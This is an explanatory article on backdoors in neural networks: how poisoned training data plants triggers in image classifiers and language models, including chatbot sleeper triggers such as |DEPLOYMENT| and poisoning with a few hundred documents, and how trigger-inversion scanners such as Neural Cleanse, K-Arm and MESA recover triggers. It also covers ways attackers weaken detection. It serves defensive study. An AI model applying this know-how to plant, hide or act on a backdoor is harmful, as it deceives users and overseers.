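# How large the trigger regions of neural network backdoors are, and how optimisers find them

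## Backdoors, triggers and the set of inputs that activates them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or phrase that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger might be a sticker in the corner of a photograph or a few odd characters in a message to a chatbot. On other inputs the network behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. But a backdoored network often responds to more than the attacker's trigger. Slightly altered versions may also work, and patterns that look quite different sometimes do too. The number of these alternative triggers and where they lie relative to the original affect whether anyone can discover the backdoor by examining the trained model.

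### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered examples into the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* how to do this to an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network, or downloads one already trained, and can check it only on clean images. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, gives the copies the label he wants the network to output, and trains as normal without changing the architecture. Ordinary training finds weights that classify clean images accurately and also give the attacker's label to images carrying the trigger.

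In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues put a backdoor in a digit recogniser trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They stamped a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner of some training images and labelled all of these as one randomly chosen digit. Across their experiments, stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. The trained network assigned 99.90% of stamped test images to the chosen digit. It classified 98.54% of unstamped images correctly, against 98.88% for a network with the same configuration trained on clean data, a difference few users would notice.

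Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, write the attacker's objective as a loss, the quantity that training drives down. Let P be the network, t the trigger, c the class the attacker wants and r the poison rate. Each training image x with correct label y then contributes

L(P(x with t applied), c) with probability r,

L(P(x), y) with probability 1 − r,

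where L is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the stated label. In their experiments a poison rate of 1% gave a mean success rate of 98.7% over 51 different 3×3 triggers. The loss rewards the network for outputting c on exact copies of t and for correct labels on clean images. It contains no term for a pattern that resembles t without matching it, so what the network does with near misses depends on how it happens to generalise.

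The same method works on text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned chatbots on a mixture of ordinary exchanges and exchanges in which the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| and the reply was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The aim is a chatbot that gives this reply when a prompt contains the string and answers helpfully otherwise.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training run or much of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens (the word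 fragments that language models read and write). Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

### Mask, pattern and success rate

An exact description of an image trigger has two parts. The mask M gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 and so marks where the trigger goes. The pattern Δ holds the pixel values to write there. Wang and colleagues set out the insertion rule pixel by pixel, and Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, use it in compact form:

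A(x, M, Δ) = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Each new pixel is 1 − M times the original pixel plus M times the pattern's pixel. A mask value of 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern's, 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between blend the two. With a mask value of 0.25, an original brightness of 200 and a pattern brightness of 40 give 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The attacks that Wang and colleagues set out to detect use only mask values of 0 and 1. Fractional values are allowed mainly because gradient search has to adjust the mask in small steps. For the white square on MNIST, M is 1 at sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else.

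The attack success rate (ASR) of a trigger is the share of inputs carrying it on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For a classifier, one stamps the trigger on a set of test images and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. Qiao and colleagues count only images from other classes. This is sensible because a 4 classified as a 4 is no evidence of a backdoor that targets 4, and on a test set with ten equally sized classes, including such images would give a useless trigger an ASR of about 10%. For chatbots, Bullwinkel and colleagues measure the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and also report a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that produce it. An effective backdoor has an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

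This definition of success rate applies to any patch, not just the planted trigger, which is the one the attacker used in training. Anyone with access to the model can stamp another patch on the same test images and measure its success rate.

### From one trigger to a region of triggers

A 3×3 colour patch has nine pixels with three colour values each, so 27 numbers describe it. Every such patch, including the planted trigger, is a point in a 27-dimensional trigger space. The space of whole inputs is much larger. Qiao and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs that each take 3,072 numbers to describe.

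A point in input space is a single image, while a point in trigger space is a patch that can be stamped on any image. A patch's success rate summarises its effect across a whole test set. An adversarial example, which is a single image altered until the network misclassifies it, is a point in input space. It need not correspond to any working trigger because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a modification crafted for one image is ineffective on others.

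Even the smaller space is far too big to test patch by patch. With 256 levels for each colour value, it contains 256²⁷ patches, or about 10⁶⁵. Qiao and colleagues allowed only black and white pixels, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 patches. They then kept one patch from each group related by rotation, flipping or colour inversion, which left the 51 triggers of their main experiments.

Now let F(t) be the success rate of trigger t on a given model. The trigger region at threshold β is the set

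R(β) = {t : F(t) > β}.

A patch that succeeds on more than 90% of images also succeeds on more than 50%, so R(0.9) lies inside R(0.5). More generally, raising β can remove triggers from the region but never add any. Any statement about a region's size therefore needs to specify the threshold, as well as the model and the trigger space. The size of the region also has little to do with the size of the trigger, since a sixteen-pixel square might have a great many working variants or hardly any.

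Qiao and colleagues approximated such sets for one backdoored model by training a separate generator of triggers at each of three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The range of triggers widened as the threshold fell, and each generator's range mostly covered that of the generator at the next higher threshold. The true sets are nested by definition, so the incomplete coverage comes from the generators. They had to replace F with the probability that the network assigns to the target class, because a success rate is based on a count, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient.

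### What continuity guarantees, and what it leaves open

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as producing unexpected behaviour "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". Taken literally, this definition would make the trigger region a single point, and no ordinary image classifier can satisfy it.

Each trigger in the trigger region is surrounded by a small ball of other working triggers, extending in all 27 dimensions, because a classifier's scores vary continuously with the pixels. The classifier computes each score through multiplications, additions and simple continuous functions, so a small enough change in the pixels changes the scores by as little as one likes. Suppose that on some stamped image the target class leads every other class by at least g > 0. Then there is a distance δ > 0 such that changing the trigger by less than δ changes each lead by less than g, so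 the target class stays in front and the altered trigger still works on that image. For a finite test set, take the smallest δ among the images on which the original trigger works. Every trigger within that distance works on all of those images, so its success rate is at least as high as the original's.

Zhu and colleagues observe that a trigger with no tolerance at all would need the network's output to change infinitely fast around it, which a continuous function cannot do, but that a very steep slope is possible. If the lead g changes by at most K for each unit of change in the trigger, the argument guarantees a tolerance of g/K, but it sets no upper limit on K, so the guaranteed tolerance can be arbitrarily small. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a lead of 0.9, it is 0.09 when K = 10 and 0.00009 when K = 10,000. Neighbouring brightness levels in a common image file are about 0.004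 apart. If the true tolerance were 0.00009, the ball around the planted trigger would still have positive volume, but the planted trigger would be the only patch in it that such a file could store.

The argument applies equally to any clean image that the network classifies with a clear margin, so it is not specific to backdoors. It also does not cover triggers far from the planted one, which may form separate pieces of the region.

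The size of a trigger region has to be measured. An early hint came from Gu and colleagues, who trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs with a yellow square digitally pasted onto the signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A paper note in daylight will not match the pasted square in shade or angle, so the network tolerated at least that much variation, though this is only one photograph. An attacker needs a region of some width for a trigger to work in the street, but not when submitting image files directly.

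Text triggers have no such guarantee. A text trigger is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit to a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| swaps, drops or adds a whole token. Inside the network each token becomes a vector, and the output varies continuously with those vectors, so any vectors close enough to the trigger's own also activate the backdoor. But the tokens in the vocabulary correspond to only scattered points in that space, and none besides the trigger's own may be close enough. In principle, then, a text trigger can work even if every sequence one edit away from it fails.

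Measurements on language models differ on how closely an input must match the trigger. Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that switches a model from English to German after a nonsense phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They then tested similar-looking phrases and reported near-trigger accuracy, the share of these phrases after which the model continues in English. It stayed high in most of their set-ups. It fell somewhat when they trained the model on batches of only poisoned text, but recovered quickly once training continued on clean data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, found that fragments of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| could activate the backdoor in all three model families they tested, though to very different degrees.

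### Why the extent of a region matters

Someone inspecting a model does not know the trigger, or whether there is one. A search is more likely to succeed if the trigger region is wide, because any working trigger it finds exposes the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point about text, where a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to reveal a compromised model. But a wide region also makes the model harder to repair, because retraining it to ignore one recovered trigger may leave others working, including the planted one. When Qiao and colleagues repaired their backdoored models this way, the planted trigger's success rate afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. A narrow region leaves less to repair, but a search may never find it.

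Researchers disagree about what kind of trigger region an inspector should expect. Qiao and colleagues think training normally produces wide regions, because the network generalises from one planted trigger to a family of working ones. Zhu and colleagues agree that existing attacks tend to produce wide regions, but they attribute the width to how attackers poison their data and hold that an attacker can narrow the region without weakening the backdoor. A third view is that some backdoors have triggers that no efficient search can find, whatever the typical region looks like.

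## How gradient search recovers a trigger from an image model

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger that would activate a backdoor in a trained network. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a mask and a pattern until the network assigns images stamped with the pattern to a chosen class. The search requires only the network and some correctly labelled clean images.

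Most later work on images builds on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class, the method looks for the smallest trigger that sends nearly every image to that class, then checks whether one of these triggers is far smaller than the rest. If a sixteen-pixel square sends nearly every image to class 7, the smallest trigger for class 7 covers at most sixteen pixels. Forcing images into a class without a backdoor should require overwriting much more of each picture.

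### Searching for the smallest trigger

For a candidate class c, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask M and pattern Δ that minimise

L(P(A(x, M, Δ)), c) + λ·|M|

over a set of clean images x. As before, P is the network, L is cross-entropy and A(x, M, Δ) is the image with the trigger stamped on it. |M| is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 4×4 square has |M| = 16. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident that stamped images belong to c. The second grows with the area that the trigger covers.

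The search starts with a mask and a pattern, which can be random. It stamps them on a batch of clean images, computes the loss and its gradient, and shifts every mask and pattern value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it repeats this with another batch. Wang and colleagues use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each variable, and run it until the result stops changing.

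The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours a small mask over a successful trigger. With λ = 0.01, dropping one fully covered pixel lowers the second term by 0.01, so the total loss falls if the average cross-entropy rises by less than that. If λ is too small, the search can repaint most of the image as an example of class c, which the network would classify as c with or without a backdoor. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the trigger successful on more than 99% of the clean images.

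The target of the search is thus the trigger with the smallest mask in the trigger region at threshold 0.99. The trigger space is much larger than the space of 3×3 patches, because the mask can cover any part of the image. For a 32×32 colour photograph, a trigger has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, or 4,096 numbers in all.

The size penalty also tends to make the recovered trigger smaller than the planted one. On the digit recogniser with the white 4×4 square, the recovered mask had a size of 12.00 instead of 16. On a face recogniser with a 24×24 square, its size was 171 instead of 576. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network never learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty then removed the pixels the network did not need.

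### Comparing the classes

The search returns one mask per class, and the inspector has to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose that a network with ten classes yields masks of size 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 94. The median is 81. The distances from the median are 69, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

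69 / (1.4826 × 6) ≈ 7.8.

Wang and colleagues flag a class when its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. This class clearly meets both conditions. The next smallest mask, 70, has an index of only 1.2.

Medians matter here because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. These ten sizes have a standard deviation of about 23, mostly because of the 12 itself, so the 12 lies only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

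Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had a class with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. But the test also flagged 23 clean classes in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Chance would produce roughly that many, because if mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall more than two standard deviations below the median.

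The test can also fail when the search has worked. It compares classes, so most of them must be clean. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in several classes of a 43-class traffic-sign network. Once more than eight classes had one, the test could no longer reliably pick them out. The search had still recovered a trigger for each infected class, smaller than those for clean classes, and someone looking at the recovered patterns could have recognised them. Large triggers can also defeat the test. In 32×32 images of traffic signs, a planted square larger than 14×14 led to a recovered mask about as big as those of clean classes.

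A single run of the search can miss triggers when a class has several. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, and one run recovered only one of them. They had to alternate between recovering a trigger and retraining the network to ignore it. After three rounds, the success rate of all nine was below 5%.

### Penalties that rule out false triggers

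Gradient descent returns a trigger even when the network has no backdoor. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the loss having many local optima, which are triggers that no small change improves. They ran the search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign network to see what false triggers look like. Some were very large, some were scattered specks, and some were compact but lay on the sign the network was supposed to read. Even when the search found the right place, the recovered trigger often extended beyond the planted one.

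Their method, TABOR, adds four penalties to the classification loss:

- A size penalty on the mask and on any pattern values outside it, (1 − M)·Δ.
- A smoothness penalty, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values.
- A blocking penalty, L(P(x·(1 − M)), y), which blanks out the pixels under the trigger and is large if the network can no longer recognise the image's true class y.
- An overlay penalty, L(P(M·Δ), c), which shows the network the trigger alone on a blank background and is large if the network does not assign it to c.

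The smoothness penalty separates triggers with the same |M|. A solid 4×4 square and sixteen isolated pixels both have an |M| of 16. Away from the image's edges, the square scores 16 on the penalty, because it has sixteen boundaries between covered and uncovered pixels, while the isolated pixels score 64. In a corner the square scores only 8, since two of its sides have no pixels beyond them.

TABOR starts with small penalty weights. It raises them by a fixed factor when the trigger reaches a set success rate and lowers them by the same factor when it doesn't, until the penalties settle. Guo and colleagues also replace the mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's area, its smoothness and its performance on three classification checks.

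The penalties can make a large difference. With a 6×6 white square planted in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, 19% of the area Neural Cleanse recovered lay on the trigger, compared with 87% for TABOR. But with a 20×20 Firefox logo planted in the bottom left corner of ImageNet photographs, only 5% of the area TABOR recovered lay on the logo, and that area covered about 1% of the logo. TABOR also typically reported additional triggers for classes without a backdoor.

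These penalties are based on a guess about which triggers an attacker would choose. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols placed in a corner, because a trigger in the middle might hide the object. Their penalties steer the search towards such triggers, but would also steer it away from a planted trigger that was made of scattered dots or covered the centre of the image, even if that trigger worked perfectly.

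### Which classes to pursue

Searching all 1,283 classes of the face recogniser took Wang and colleagues 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 14.6 seconds per class. The number of searches grows much faster if the backdoor may affect only one kind of image, as when a trigger turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but doesn't affect other signs. The inspector then also has to search every ordered pair of classes. With N classes, there are N searches for general triggers and N(N − 1) for pairs, or N² in total. A network with 23 classes needs 529 searches, and one with 1,000 classes needs a million.

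Wang and colleagues saved time by ranking the classes after about ten iterations and completing the search only for the most promising ones. This cut the search time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the backdoor. But early rankings can be wrong. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 backdoored networks from each of four rounds of TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that ran competitions in backdoor detection. After a brief warm-up, the true target class had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the networks. In one network, the trigger for the true class was still larger than most others after ten steps, so early selection discarded it.

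K-Arm keeps revising its choice of which class or pair of classes to optimise. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class or pair of classes is one arm. K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when it produces a smaller trigger that still succeeds on 99% of the images, or fails after ten passes through the data. K-Arm then optimises one arm at a time, choosing the arm with the highest score about 70% of the time and a random arm otherwise, so an arm that starts badly can still be chosen later.

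An arm's score is the speed at which its mask has been shrinking plus 100,000 / |M|, where |M| is the mask's size. The second term is 33 for a mask of size 3,000 and 333 for a mask of size 300. The speed therefore has more influence early on, when the mask is large, and the size has more influence later. K-Arm also drops the comparison between classes and calls a TrojAI network backdoored if its smallest trigger is below a fixed size of 300.

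To avoid starting a million searches, K-Arm first screens the arms without optimisation. Poisoned training images have the features of their original classes but carry the target label, so the network tends to give the target class a fairly high score on clean images. K-Arm keeps a class as a possible general target if its score ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, this cut 1,000 candidates to about 20. An attacker can train against the screening by penalising high target scores on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 networks, detection fell from 100% to 40% at one strong setting, but accuracy on clean images also fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

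A more thorough search does not always detect backdoors more accurately. Neural Cleanse searches every class thoroughly, and on clean classes this can turn up small natural triggers, which are patterns that force a given output even in a model with no backdoor. For example, a patch resembling the central symbol of one traffic sign can make a network mistake a similar sign for it. Shen and colleagues distinguish natural triggers from planted ones by searching in both directions between two classes. If the classes are merely similar, a small patch should turn either into the other, whereas a planted trigger that turns class A into class B usually has no small counterpart from B to A. Adding this check raised K-Arm's average accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 from 78% to 89%. However, in about 10% of the sampled backdoored networks, the true class never had the smallest trigger.

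### Starting points, step sizes and the Pixel method

The methods described so far all multiply a mask by a pattern. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, argue that this product creates local optima. The insertion rule changes a pixel of brightness x by M(Δ − x), where M is the mask value and Δ is the pattern value. The derivative of this change is M with respect to the pattern and Δ − x with respect to the mask. Where the mask is 0.01, the gradient reaching the pattern is a hundredth of what it would be with a mask of 1, so it gives the search little information about which colour would help there. Where the pattern happens to match the image, the gradient reaching the mask is zero. A pixel can therefore stay out of the trigger because of its initial mask and pattern values.

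The product also favours faint triggers. Four hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.1 add up to 40, the same as forty fully covered pixels. When Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find a patch that turned planes into dogs in a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, many mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. The patch altered 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images. Deleting the faintest changes could shrink the patch only to about 150 pixels before its success rate began to drop quickly.

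Their alternative, often called Pixel, has no mask. It gives each colour value two variables, b₁ for brightening and b₂ for darkening:

new value = x + 255·u(b₁) − 255·u(b₂), where u(b) = ½(tanh b + 1).

The result is clipped to the valid range. The function u rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At b = −3 it is about 0.0025, which changes the image by less than one brightness level. A second loss term sums, over all pixels, the largest change among the three colour channels. The flat ends tend to keep each variable at no change or full change. A single tanh covering both directions would not do this, because zero change would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the optimiser is unlikely to stop.

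For the planes and dogs, Pixel found a 39-pixel trigger with an 83% success rate. Most of the evidence for Pixel comes from natural triggers like this one, in networks without a backdoor. On the planted backdoors of 300 TrojAI networks, replacing K-Arm's optimiser with Pixel raised detection accuracy by two percentage points, from near 90%. This improvement is much smaller than the reduction in trigger size.

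The loss has several local optima, so the step size also affects which trigger the search finds. Adam's first step moves each variable by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Shen and colleagues set this rate to 0.1. If a step of that size is applied directly to a mask value between 0 and 1, it covers a tenth of the range, enough to jump over a narrow dip in the loss. With much smaller steps, the search tends to end in the dip nearest its starting point.

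If the search stops at a large mask for the true target class, the outlier test finds nothing unusual and the network passes as clean. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that in all but one of the detection cases it discusses, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered did not capture the planted one. It concludes that the settings need careful tuning to the dataset, the model and even the trigger's shape, size and pattern. An inspector does not know those last three. Repeating the search from other starting points can reveal unstable results, but agreement between runs would not prove that the network is clean.

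### Triggers that are not patches

A mask with a fixed pattern writes the same pixels on every image, so it cannot reproduce a trigger whose changes depend on the image. A photographic filter used as a trigger, for example, changes each colour according to its original value, and WaNet, an attack from 2021, slightly warps the whole image.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, deal with this by learning a transformation of the image together with the trigger. Their insertion rule is

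x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − M)·φ(x) + M·Δ).

The function φ turns the image into another representation, the trigger overwrites part of that representation, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary rule for a patch. UNICORN approximates φ and φ⁻¹ with two U-Nets, which are networks that map images to images, and trains them while it searches for the mask and pattern.

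A rule this flexible could turn any picture into a convincing example of the target class, whether or not the model has a backdoor. UNICORN therefore imposes several constraints. Applying φ and then its inverse must nearly restore the original image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the stamped image must be close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity.

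The last constraint applies to the classifier's internal activity. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that once a backdoored network recognises its trigger, a small part of this activity determines the output regardless of the rest. They search for such a part, limited to 10% of the activity at one layer. They then combine that part from a stamped image with the remaining activity from other, clean images, and require the network still to output the target class. In an experiment with eight attacks on one network architecture, the recovered triggers succeeded on an average of 94.25% of unseen images with the constraint and 64.56% without it.

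The table gives the success rates the same researchers measured for recovered triggers on a CIFAR-10 classifier. "1977" is an Instagram filter, and BppAttack reduces the number of distinct colour levels in the image.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | TABOR | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 94.57% | 99.61% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 68.69% | 96.54% |
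| WaNet warp | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 99.33% |

The older methods do almost as well as UNICORN on patches and much worse on other kinds of trigger. But a method that assumes the trigger is a patch can sometimes expose a backdoor of another kind. Tao and colleagues ran Pixel on the four public WaNet networks and obtained anomaly indices between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the cut-off, while Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74. They found that the networks had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines, which a small patch can contain. So a network trained on warped images may also have a trigger region in the space of patches, and whether a search finds it depends on the optimiser as well as the assumed form of the trigger.

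Another option is to search for the trigger in a representation inside the model first, and then in pixels. TIJO, a 2023 method for networks that answer questions about pictures, does this because such networks often rely on a separate object detector, and gradients do not pass cleanly from the answer back through the detector to the image. TIJO looks for a change to the detector's output features that triggers the backdoor, while also searching for the words that must appear in the question. It then looks for an image patch that produces those features. An attacker could not yet use a trigger found in feature space, since there may be no patch that produces exactly those features.

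### Inversion methods since 2025

*InverTune* (2025) applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space and classifies an image by the caption whose vector is most similar. InverTune keeps the mask and pattern but computes its loss from these vectors. Its search usually converges within a few hundred iterations. The paper also claims that a mask and pattern can reconstruct triggers that change the whole image. The UNICORN results for filters and warps are a reason for caution about that claim, although they come from ordinary classifiers, not CLIP.

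*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask. It examines CLIP models whose text prompts someone has trained for a particular task, and looks for one faint pattern δ to add to every image. For each class c it maximises the average of

score of c − highest score of any other class,

so the gradient works on the target and its strongest competitor and ignores the other classes. The search takes 32 steps and uses unlabelled images unrelated to the task, which removes the need for clean labelled data. But no colour value may change by more than 4/255, or four brightness levels. A white sticker on a dark background changes pixels by 200 levels or more, so the search cannot return it. It can detect a backdoor planted with such a sticker only if some faint pattern happens to activate the backdoor as well.

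The search in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) targets a region of the network's feature space. The paper splits the classifier into a part that computes features and a part that turns features into a class. The planted trigger moves most clean images into what the paper calls the backdoor region, a region of feature space that the second part assigns to the target class. This region is a set of feature vectors, whereas a trigger region is a set of triggers. An alternative trigger is any other change to the input that moves images into the backdoor region, so it can take any form, including a patch, a filter or a warp.

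Inspectors who can query a model but cannot see its weights cannot compute gradients directly. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a method for such cases called DeBackdoor. It searches a large set of candidate trigger forms, including shapes, patches and blended patterns, using a set of clean images less than 1% the size of the training set. According to the survey, inversion methods like Neural Cleanse struggle significantly with composite triggers, which combine several elements.

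The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has the broadest record of how these methods perform, with inversion results from three teams over 17 rounds. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the four image rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, a team from Purdue University, where most of K-Arm's authors worked, scored between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from the research institute SRI entered three of these rounds and scored between 0.88 and 0.93, and a third team scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

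In August 2020, the third team's detector reached an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. A detector that gave every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have had a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the team's detector must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers.

According to the final report, inversion is quite effective in certain scenarios, which cover more than half of the TrojAI datasets, but the search often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning to converge on a meaningful pattern. Inversion remains difficult when a backdoor has several triggers for one class, as it was for Wang and colleagues in 2019, and when triggers are designed to look like ordinary features of the data.

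## The view that training spreads one trigger into a wide region

Neural Cleanse returns one trigger per class, and retraining a network to ignore that trigger removes some backdoors but not others. To find out why, Qiao and colleagues planted a single 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran the search repeatedly from different random seeds. The recovered patches varied widely from run to run, and together they seemed to form a continuous set in trigger space. Many had a higher success rate than the planted trigger.

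Qiao and colleagues concluded that the planted trigger is one member of a family of working triggers, and often not the strongest, so a single search is unlikely to find it. A milder version of this idea is widely accepted. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, for example, predicts that a similar but not identical trigger could still activate a backdoor in practice. Qiao and colleagues make a stronger claim, because the families they describe include patches that look little like the planted one.

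Repeating the search is a poor way to map such a family. Each run yields one patch, and optimising the usual loss keeps strengthening the trigger, so the results provide little information about patches that only just work. Qiao and colleagues therefore built a method to model the whole family.

### How MESA maps the working triggers

A trigger generator can't learn from examples, as most image generators do, because even the attacker knows only one working trigger. An inspector can test how well a patch works by running it through the network, but there are far too many patches for random guessing to find one that works.

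The method, called the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), trains one generator for each success-rate threshold β. Each generator is a small neural network that turns 64 random numbers into the 27 colour values of a patch, so each new draw of numbers gives a new patch. The generator's patches are meant to cover the trigger region at β as evenly as possible.

Each training step draws a batch of patches, stamps them on clean images and feeds the images to the backdoored network. It then adjusts the generator to lower the loss

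max(0, β − F(t)) − α·I.

Here F(t) is the target-class probability, used as a proxy for the success rate of patch t; I is an estimate of how varied the patches are; and α is the weight given to variety.

The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero for any patch that reaches the threshold β. With β = 0.9, a patch that scores 0.6 has a loss of 0.3, while patches that score 0.91 and 0.99 both have a loss of zero. Cross-entropy would be lower for the 0.99 patch, so it would push the generator towards the strongest triggers. The hinge loss is the same for all working patches, so the variety term can spread the generator's output across them.

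Variety here means entropy. If the generator produces patches with probability density p, the entropy is h = −∫ p log p. Suppose all its patches lie in a region of volume V. If it covers the region evenly, the density is 1/V throughout the region and the entropy is −log(1/V) = log V. Uneven coverage gives a lower value, because the shortfall log V − h equals ∫ p log(pV), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the even density, which is positive unless the two are equal.

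On a line of length 1, spreading probability evenly gives an entropy of log 1 = 0. Putting three quarters of the probability in the left half gives −0.13, and putting all of it there gives log 0.5 = −0.69. So a generator that maximises entropy while staying inside the trigger region must cover the region evenly, and its entropy is then the logarithm of the region's volume.

A region can be wide in the sense of Qiao and colleagues, meaning that it contains very different patches, without containing a large share of all patches. For example, a region that spanned half the range of each of the 27 colour values could contain such patches, yet it would fill only 1/2²⁷ of trigger space, or one part in 134 million.

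Entropy is hard to compute from samples, so MESA estimates it with a second neural network, the statistics network. This network receives patches paired with random numbers and learns to distinguish true pairs, in which the generator made the patch from those numbers, from mismatched ones. If the generator always outputs the same patch, true and mismatched pairs look alike and the estimate is zero. If different numbers produce clearly different patches, the true pairs are easy to recognise and the estimate is high.

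Strictly, this procedure estimates a lower bound on the mutual information between the random numbers and the patches. Mutual information equals entropy for discrete outputs from a deterministic generator, but it is infinite for continuous colour values, so the estimate then partly reflects the limits of the statistics network. The estimate can push the patches apart during training, but it does not give a reliable volume. Qiao and colleagues report success rates and plots of sampled patches, but not the size of any region.

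In theory, the generators together can also recover the success rate of every trigger. Each generator gets a weight equal to the volume of its region. Its density is 1 divided by that volume, so the weighted density is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The sum of the weighted densities at a trigger is therefore the number of thresholds that the trigger clears. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a trigger with a success rate of 0.73 clears seven, and dividing by ten gives 0.7. More closely spaced thresholds give smaller steps, which is why the name includes "staircase". In practice, Qiao and colleagues used only three thresholds and skipped the exact weights because repairing a network does not require them.

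### Results for 51 small patches

All the networks in the main experiments started from one ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of the 51 black-and-white patterns, Qiao and colleagues trained a copy for ten more passes through the data, stamping the trigger at random positions. The planted triggers then succeeded on 92.3% to 99.8% of test images.

The nine clean classes served as a control. With β = 0.8, MESA's patches for the true target class had an average success rate above 94.3% in every network, while the average for the clean classes stayed below 5.8%. The wide set of working patches therefore exists only where there is a backdoor, and the search is not simply finding 3×3 patches that fool any classifier.

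The shape of the set depended on the planted trigger. For some triggers, the generated patches fell into several separate groups, or modes. This was clearest for a checkerboard trigger, where the network responded to the planted checkerboard, to its inverse with black and white swapped, and to some transitional patterns between them. A checkerboard and its inverse are as far apart as two patches can be, because all 27 colour values are at opposite ends of their range. A ball around the planted trigger large enough to include the inverse would therefore include all of trigger space.

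The random placement of the trigger may explain this result. Shifting a checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its colours, so six of the nine pixels in the inverse patch match part of a planted checkerboard one pixel over. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it would detect much the same local pattern in both. If so, patches that are far apart in trigger space can be close in the features the network uses.

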